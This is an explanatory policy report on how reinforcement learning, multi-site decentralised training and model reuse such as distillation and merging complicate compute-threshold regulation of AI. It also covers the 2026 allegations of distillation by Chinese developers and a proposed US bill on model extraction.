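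A training stage's data and scale do not always predict its effect on general ability. DeepSeek trained V3.2's base on 944 billion tokens so that it would need less computation, and in tests the model performed about as well as its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 probably needed less than 10% extra compute, yet it scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its likely base. Some of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. Legal proposals often set a threshold at a share of the original compute, such as the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest or the one third in the European guidelines. Such a threshold would cover Composer 2 but probably not o1.

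### Whether fine-tuning adds ability

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that it is generally accepted that fine-tuning usually only "modulates" a model's general abilities. If so, regulators could mostly ignore fine-tuning and look at the base model. Researchers test this by giving a model several attempts at each problem. The pass@1 score is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share it solves at least once in 32 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but leaves pass@32 unchanged, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve.

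Several experiments fit that explanation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched the gains from reinforcement learning on single-attempt reasoning tests without any training, by choosing more carefully among the base model's possible answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which starting the answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain.

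There is also a theoretical reason to expect this result. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model something completely new by improving simpler skills that the model then combines. A model gets no useful score from a task it never solves, but it can improve those simpler skills on easier problems. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, it will solve the hard one about 4% of the time. Testing the base model would not have revealed this ability, though one could still say it was there all along.

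Results from larger training runs support this second view. In K2-Horizon's office-work run, pass@1 rose from 73% to 89%, so most of the improvement was in reliability. But the share of tasks that the model failed on all 32 attempts also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%. Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both improved on held-out tasks, and concluded that reinforcement learning was "not merely reweighting" solutions the model already had. Neither result is conclusive, because a base model that fails 32 times might succeed on the thousandth attempt.

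The gains can also extend to tasks the model wasn't trained on. None of K2-Horizon's five reinforcement learning runs targeted Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, but the merged model scored 46% on it, up from 38% before those runs.

The amount of training probably explains some of the disagreement. In the school maths study, short reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, but 2,000 further steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41% even under lenient scoring. The model's starting ability also matters. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability on tasks a model can already do, and may add new abilities on tasks just beyond its reach.

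A gain in reliability alone can matter to a regulator. The small model in the school maths study originally solved those 29 problems in about 24% of single attempts. An agent that succeeded at that rate on each of ten consecutive steps would complete all ten less than once in a million tries. A regulator who judged a heavily fine-tuned model by its base would miss a gain in reliability, whether or not the underlying skills were new.

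## Training across several sites

Developers can train one model on chips at two or more sites at once, which splits the run by location, just as restarts and planned stages split it over time. Each site's records then cover only part of the run. Google and OpenAI have trained large models across multiple sites, and since 2024 startups and volunteers have done it over ordinary internet connections.

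### Why training normally needs fast links

The usual way to spread training over many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the training text. At each step, every group calculates an adjustment to the weights. The groups then average their adjustments so that all the copies stay identical.

Exchanging weight adjustments between sites at every training step takes a lot of traffic. At two bytes per weight, one full set of adjustments for Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 1.8 hours, while the training step itself lasts seconds. Links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, and a large cluster has thousands of them.

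*Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a milder case, in which a training step takes four seconds and an exchange over the public internet takes 60. If the sites exchange adjustments after every step, the chips compute for four seconds out of every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

Good networks and software can solve much of the problem. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 km apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it had reached in a single data centre. Sites with slower connections have to exchange data less often.

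### How low-communication training works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps at a time. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps, typically 500, using an ordinary training algorithm (the inner optimiser). Site i ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
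3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, and the k sites average these changes: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
4. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the shared weights. In the simplest version, new θ = θ − η × Δ, where η sets the size of the update.
5. Every site receives the new weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites end the round with 0.90 and 0.96. The weight fell by 0.10 at one site and 0.04 at the other, an average of 0.07. With η set to 1, the new weight is 0.93, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds falls further than it would from averaging alone.

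In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps. At four bytes per weight, one set of changes takes up 0.6 gigabytes, so each group would have sent 38 terabytes if it had shared its changes after every step. Sharing them every 500 steps reduced this to 77 gigabytes over 128 exchanges. The resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a model trained by ordinary data parallelism with the same compute. Exchanging changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

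In the internet example above, an exchange every 500 steps would keep the chips computing for 97% of the time.

Those first experiments stopped at 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that a later version matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. That version sends the model in pieces while training continues. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that, in a simulation of eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. However, Rahman expects the copies of the model to drift apart as the number of sites grows, so that a widely scattered run needs more chips than a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

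### Why developers use several sites

The largest companies train across several sites mainly because of the electricity needed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* put the demand of the biggest runs in 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cited projections of at least 5 gigawatts by 2030. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, describes the same constraint on clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

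Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can train one model together. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles apart, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance to the availability of land and power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training jobs that are outgrowing any single facility. The company built a dedicated fibre network that lets the sites exchange results almost continuously, so their traffic would look quite different from a DiLoCo run's. Neither Microsoft announcement names a model that the linked sites have finished training.

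Federated learning exists mainly because of privacy, since the law may stop hospitals from pooling patient records. Its classic form averages the participants' copies of the model, as in the example above, and Douillard and colleagues built DiLoCo on it. According to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), one difference is that a DiLoCo site keeps its inner optimiser's state between rounds.

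Institutions also hold different kinds of data. One hospital might treat mostly children, so its copy of the model would learn different things than the other hospitals' copies. Douillard and colleagues tested a similar situation by sorting their training text so that each group of chips received a different kind. The final model was about as good as one trained on randomly divided text. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that this could make private data such as conversations and car telemetry available for training, and cites a plan by two companies, Vana and Flower Labs, for a model owned by its users. Large language models trained on such data still seem to be rare.

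Universities and volunteers pool chips because none of them has enough alone. The policy writer Dean Ball noted in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that most universities have a few hundred GPUs at best, shared among the whole faculty. *Agora* (2026) describes a run by the company Pluralis Research that used 330 contributors' machines over 40 days. Most of the machines had consumer graphics chips, and they joined and left throughout the run. Each machine held only one part of the model.

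Another reason to split up a training run is to limit the effect of chip failures, since one failed chip can stop an ordinary run. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, a central coordinator merges updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the rest. It was tested in a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. Divided into eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 27% in ordinary training and 58% in ordinary training with software that could drop failed chips and resume after a pause.

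The same design lets a developer borrow idle chips. In one test, extra groups joined and left on a simulated day-and-night cycle, and the run finished the same amount of training in 38% less time. The owner of a borrowed site would have records of a job that ran for some hours, stopped, and started again the next day.

### How large the runs have become

Companies have probably trained the largest multi-site models, but they publish little about them. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Neither company has disclosed how far apart the data centres were. *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, quotes Google as saying that it trained Gemini across multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each.

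Public projects disclose much more. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with approved contributors on different continents. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that their machines trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges of updates, and that each exchange took about eight minutes. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could help train the paper's own model, also called Covenant-72B. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146, and exchanged them in 70 seconds. At least 70 participants contributed, though only about 17 at any one time.

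The figures for the first three runs below come from Lidin and colleagues, with FLOP calculated by the 6 × N × D formula.

| Run | Participants | Sites | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | approved contributors | up to 14 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience | approved contributors | not given | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
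| Covenant-72B | anyone with the hardware | about 17 at a time | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo run | one company | 4 US regions | 12 billion | not given | not given |
| Nvidia's two-site test | one company | 2 | 340 billion | not given | not given |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Llama 2 70B's 65.6%. Meta trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as much text, and it beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the largest public run was still years behind the best models of its time.

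In May 2026 Rahman described Covenant-72B as the largest published DiLoCo-type training run. Its total compute was under 5% of the European threshold and about half the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. Its developers had no reason to hide the run from the European or Californian authorities, but its records would have had many features that a monitor might associate with structuring.

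### What one site's records show

If four sites share a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP equally, each performs 5 × 10^24, which is half the European threshold, while the model's total is twice the threshold. Each site's operator could measure its own compute perfectly and still not know the total.

Covenant-72B's training was split into much smaller shares. With at least 70 participants, the average contribution was less than 7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which the proposed treaty would begin monitoring, even though the whole run was well above it.

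A monitor with access to the weights could learn more from them than from the operation count. A DiLoCo site holds a full copy of the model, which may be far too large for the amount of text processed there. After each exchange, the site continues from weights that its own training did not produce. The monitor could tell from these signs that other sites are involved, but not who runs them or whether anyone has reported the total operation count.

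Network records would contain regular bursts of traffic, about every 21 minutes for Covenant-72B and every 46 for INTELLECT-1. An announced run and a concealed one would produce the same bursts if they used the same method. Scheduled backups to another data centre could look similar. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that traffic volumes and addresses might help expose parallel structuring, but cloud providers would have to share information before any detector could add up the jobs.

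Adding up every participant's chips can also give too high a total. In an average round of Covenant-72B's training, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the project used only 16.9 of the updates. It used at most 20 per round and left out those that seemed poor or copied. If every participant did a full share of training, a monitor that counted all their chips would overestimate the compute that went into the model by about 44%. Whether a rule should count the discarded work is a matter of definition.

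### Signs of an honest joint run

An honest joint training run usually has an identifiable person or organization responsible for it. Microsoft owns its linked sites, announced the connection and explained why it needed to link them. INTELLECT-1 had a list of approved contributors. A group of hospitals would normally have a named lead institution, a contract covering the use of patient data, and a research plan written before training began. If the developer also notified a regulator in advance, the regulator would know which sites' compute to add together before any of them triggered an alarm.

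Joint runs commonly have a shared coordinator, which can provide useful evidence. In Google's system, each group of chips regularly reports to the coordinator the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed. The token counts are enough to work out the training compute for the whole run. A run split up to evade a rule may well have a coordinator too, so finding one proves little. It counts in the developer's favour if they voluntarily disclose the coordinator and its totals match the records of the separate sites.

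Some legitimate training runs have no list of participants. Covenant-72B's participants appear on a public blockchain only as ID numbers. These can change owners, so even the developers know only the minimum number of people who took part. But its developer, Covenant AI, published the method and released checkpoints from during and after training. A monitor that treated anonymous participants as proof of evasion would have wrongly flagged Covenant-72B, the largest public run of its kind.

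### Whether multi-site training defeats thresholds

Ball argued in 2024 that training across data centres could make compute thresholds much less useful. One of his examples was a know-your-customer rule, under which a data centre must verify the identity of anyone renting enough compute to train a large model. The threshold applies to each facility separately. A customer who spread the work over enough facilities would stay below it at every one, and would know from the rule how small each piece had to be.

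This objection is stronger against limits on facilities than against limits on models. The European threshold applies to a model's total compute, wherever the chips are, so spreading the work over ten sites does not change the developer's duties, though it makes a breach harder for outsiders to find. Under a limit for each facility, splitting the work can mean that the rule never applies.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that nobody knew whether the technique would work across data centres with different owners or different types of chip. He was not very worried about the leading companies using it to hide their training, and pointed out that nearly everyone in AI research had legitimate reasons to want it. Some of that technical uncertainty has since gone. Covenant-72B combined chips from many owners, and Google has mixed two generations of its own chips in one run. But Covenant-72B used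 less than a two-hundredth of the 10^26 operations that Ball had in mind.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that the new methods change how developers use compute without reducing how much they need. Anyone training a leading model still has to obtain a vast number of chips, so export controls and other chip restrictions remain effective. It describes work on detecting parallel structuring as preliminary.

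Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that existing technical measures are insufficient, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such training detectable again. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives some of the reasoning. A scattered operation needs more chips than a single cluster and more technicians, any of whom might report it, and inspectors who find one site may find evidence that leads to the rest. However, MIRI acknowledges that the operator of a single discovered site could deny doing anything prohibited.

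Most of that system does not exist yet. The registry is a proposal, and Rahman notes that current chips lack the features needed to verify their location. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, but it does not cover unauthorised training. MIRI also assumes a strict international treaty with inspections. For now, Ball's criticism of limits on single facilities holds, and the reply describes what governments could build if they wanted a threshold to work even when training is spread across several sites.

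Registration rules would also cover honest projects. MIRI's proposed treaty requires registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, a threshold chosen so that ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident. Participants in Covenant-72B each needed at least eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s by Rahman's figures for a closely related chip, so all of them would have had to register. The treaty's definition of a cluster also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Read literally, it might apply to a hobbyist who lent a single graphics card to a project like Agora.

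## Reusing models: distillation, merging and starting from old weights

A developer who already has a trained model can often make another with far less computation than the first one took. The new model might learn from the old one's answers, start from its weights, or combine the weights of several models. Much of the computation behind it then happened in earlier training runs, sometimes at another company. Developers mostly reuse models to save money on training and on running the finished product.

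### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text, so from a sentence about the capital of Australia, the student learns that the answer is Canberra. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. Training on those probabilities gives the student more information from the same sentence, including that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

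Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. In distillation, the loss is a mix of two parts:

L = (1 − α) × L_data + α × T² × KL

L_data is the ordinary training loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the student gave to the correct token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q, added up over every token in the vocabulary:

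KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The gap is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the teacher counts. For the KL part, both models divide their raw scores by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so answers the teacher rated as unlikely have more influence on the student's training. A higher temperature also shrinks the adjustments to the student's weights, and the factor T² compensates for this.

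Suppose the student gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%, with T set to 1. L_data is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.3) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.1), or 0.23. With α at 0.5, the loss is 0.37.

Hinton and colleagues tried distillation on a standard handwritten-digit test. A large network made 67 errors, and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

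Distillation adds the computation needed to run the teacher. For each token, training the student takes about six operations per parameter, and the teacher's prediction takes two. With a teacher of 405 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, that is 810 billion operations for the teacher and 48 billion for the student, or about 17 times as many for the teacher. A cloud provider could mistake the teacher's computation for ordinary use of a finished model, as with reinforcement learning. Developers can store the teacher's predictions and train several students on them without running the teacher again.

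### Training on written answers

A simpler form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. The teacher generates answers to a set of questions, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them as if a person had written them. The loss is only L_data. Because the developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, the teacher can be another company's model, available only through a website or a paid interface.

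Distillation can work with very little text. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. With the chips running at full speed, the training would have used at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Pre-training the original Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much.

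*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares fine-tuning on written answers with reinforcement learning, using a closely related 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought the model to 47% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning it instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model brought it to 73%, compared with 80% for R1 itself.

The teacher can also grade the student's work. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes how probable each token is. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives it a single score at the end.

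### Merging, pruning and enlarging

The fine-tuned models in the section on staged training all started from old weights and kept the shape of the original model. Large models are still commonly built this way. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Other methods change the old weights before training continues, or skip further training.

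Merging combines several models into one by averaging their weights:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ

Each θ is the full set of weights of one model, and the shares w add up to 1. The models normally need a common ancestor, because models that started from different random weights are usually too different for their average to work, even though copies of one model that learned different skills are often still similar enough. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged several fine-tuned versions of an image classifier and got a model more accurate than the best single version.

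Merging models takes very little computation. When the K2 Team merged its five models of 375 billion parameters, a plain average would have taken about 3.4 trillion operations, which a chip running at the speed achieved in Meta's Llama 3 training run could perform in about a hundredth of a second. A monitor that counted only the operations in that job would record almost no compute, even though the merged model combines the results of five separate training runs.

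To shrink a model by pruning, the developer runs some text through it, measures which layers or smaller components contribute least, and deletes them. The developer then repairs the damage by distillation, with the original model as the teacher. The remaining weights give the student a much better start than random weights would.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model. For *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues took two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked the rest into a 48-layer model. Further training recovered the performance lost by joining them. Another method, upcycling, copies parts of the model several times and adds a router that sends each token to only a few of the copies. The copies start out identical and specialise during training.

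### How much compute reuse saves

Some of the largest reported savings come from pruning. In *Nemotron Elastic* (2025), Taghibakhshi and colleagues at Nvidia started from a reasoning model with 12 billion parameters and produced versions with 9 billion and 6 billion in a single training run of 110 billion tokens. They report a saving of more than 360-fold over training the family from scratch, and about sevenfold over earlier compression methods.

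Savings in the later stages of training are smaller but still large. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 68% on AIME 2024 using 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74% using 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment for *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) and also counted the compute used for the teacher's predictions. It estimated that the method needed 9 times less compute than continuing to train on written answers if those answers already existed, and 30 times less if the teacher still had to generate them.

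Komatsuzaki, Puigcerver and colleagues reported in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) that upcycling, which means enlarging a trained model and training it further, produced a better model than training the enlarged design from scratch. The further training used about half as much compute as the original model's pre-training, and the model trained from scratch used as much as that pre-training. This advantage may not last at larger scales, because Liew, Kato and Takase found in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) that upcycling becomes less efficient at large compute budgets.

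Most of these figures leave out the compute used to train the original model, and including it makes the savings much smaller. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch. Training the whole family, including the original, took only 1.8 times less compute than training all three models from scratch.

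Busbridge and colleagues at Apple examined this trade-off in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) and found that distillation beats ordinary training when the teacher already exists or will serve many students, up to a level of compute that depends on the student's size. A developer that would have to train a teacher for just one student usually does better to spend all the compute on the student directly. An investigator could therefore reasonably ask why a developer built a huge teacher only to produce a single small model, since doing so usually wastes money, but distilling from a model the company already sells needs no special explanation.

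### A small student of a large teacher

Distillation is a concern for regulators because a student can have much of the ability of a teacher above a compute threshold while its own training stays below it. For example, Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, according to the company's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token. It would have crossed the threshold after 5.8 trillion tokens, and Meta described a data mix of more than 30 trillion.

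The European guidelines add the teacher's compute in such cases. But a monitor that looked only at Maverick's run would miss the connection to the teacher, because the two models have different shapes and their weights can't be compared.

Meta had an ordinary reason to make Maverick, which is cheaper to run than Behemoth, and it named Behemoth as the teacher in the same announcement. Maverick can run on a single server with eight H100 chips, and it needs about a seventeenth of the operations per token that Behemoth would. Training happens once, while a popular model answers questions for months or years, so running it can easily cost more than training it.

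Muralidharan and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter student model on 94 billion tokens. Each token took 48 billion operations for the student and 30 billion for the teacher's predictions, so the distillation took about 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The student uses 14 billion fewer operations than the teacher to process each token, so after about 520 billion tokens it has saved as much compute as the distillation used. In May 2025 Google reported processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month across its products, which is more than 520 billion an hour.

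A threshold also doesn't capture a student model's limits. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), but it can preserve selected skills in a cheaper system. A student that matches its teacher at competition maths may be much weaker at everything else. Regulators have most reason for concern when the preserved skill is dangerous.

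### The accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation became the subject of an international dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using Claude models to train their own. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, so a typical one might not have attracted much attention.

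Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The requests mostly concerned programming, the use of software tools and reasoning. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces scores for reinforcement learning.

Many of the requests would have seemed harmless one at a time. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Such a prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic used internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, it also compared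 the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

Traffic patterns alone would have been weaker evidence. Anthropic suggested that DeepSeek spread its requests across accounts to increase throughput and reliability, as well as to avoid detection. Any large customer might divide its requests for the first two reasons. But a customer with permission to use the service would have no obvious need for false names.

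Anthropic is also an interested party. It competes with the companies it accused and has long supported restrictions on chip sales to China, and its post describes the evidence without including the underlying records. Other American organisations have made similar accusations. OpenAI had complained of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White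 House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

The most detailed government accusation came in September, in a joint advisory by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They alleged that all six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was central to their development strategy. Moonshot alone had drawn on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

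China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, in some cases on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over the accusations. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

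### Access and technique

The two governments disagreed less about distillation itself than their statements suggest. The American agencies called it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". Anthropic also described it as legitimate, and noted that leading companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Both objected to how the Chinese companies had reached the models, which was through false accounts and resellers and against the terms of use. In its statement, as Xinhua reported it, the ministry defended the technique and did not address the allegation of false accounts.

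Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, criticised the phrase "distillation attack" in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, arguing that it would associate the abuse of American models with a method that universities and businesses depend on. Lambert agreed that some Chinese companies were abusing access to those models and that this should stop. American developers also use other companies' models as teachers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that AI companies generally do this to one another.

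Sokhansanj also concludes that existing American law mostly does not treat distillation as theft. A distiller doesn't copy the model's code or weights, so copyright in the software doesn't apply, and model outputs have copyright protection only where a person contributed enough to them. Trade secret law protects only information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and a chatbot gives its answers to anyone with an account. The strongest argument for a trade secret claim is that mass querying reveals more than an ordinary customer could learn, but Sokhansanj thinks the claim would probably fail on the facts the companies have described.

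Using false accounts may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), using permitted access for a purpose that the terms forbid is generally not enough to break that law. The case for a violation is much stronger if a company cuts off a customer who then returns under a false identity. Two developers could therefore train identical student models on the same answers, and only the one who gained access under a false name might face a hacking charge.

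### The proposed American law

A bill in Congress would create penalties aimed specifically at this conduct. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, does not use the word "distillation" in the version introduced in April. It targets a "model extraction attack", defined as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

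- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to develop or train another model.

The bill exempts training that complies with the owner's terms or that the owner has expressly authorised, and describes such training as a legitimate research method.

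The first two conditions match the accusations of 2026 fairly closely. The last one goes further, because it does not require deception. A French start-up that opened an account in its own name, paid for its usage and trained a small model on the answers would meet the definition if the terms of service prohibited this. It could also count as an "entity of concern", a category that covers any foreign organisation conducting such an attack, whether or not it has links to China. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank that otherwise considers the bill a good vehicle for legislation, criticised the definition as too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. The companies whose models the law would protect write those terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of outputs to build competing systems.

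Under the bill, officials may infer the purpose of the querying from circumstances such as its volume, pattern and timing, the coordinated use of several accounts, a focus on particular abilities, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same evidence against MiniMax. Most of these signs could also fit an honest customer. For example, a company testing its new model against Claude might send many similar questions shortly before releasing it, and a large business may have many accounts.

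The extraction would also have to be unauthorised and meet one of the listed conditions, so an inferred purpose would not be enough by itself. The government would publish a list of the attackers it identified and consider adding them to the list of companies that face American export restrictions. It could also freeze their property in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A separate bipartisan proposal from October would have the federal government develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

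### How much distillation contributed

People who agree about the false accounts still disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from them. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called distillation one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said it was part of the reason for China's rapid progress, in remarks quoted by Just Security.

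Anthropic's own figures cast some doubt on the stronger claim. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies, yet its models are among the most powerful in China. On that evidence, its use of Claude may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. But the figures cover only Anthropic's models over a limited period, and the security agencies allege that DeepSeek also used several others.

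The volume of text doesn't settle the question either. Billions of tokens may contribute a lot, even though they are a small fraction of the trillions that go into pre-training. In the *s1* experiment, 1,000 well-chosen examples nearly doubled a model's score in competition maths, but they would have been of little use if the model hadn't already learned a great deal from 18 trillion tokens of other text.

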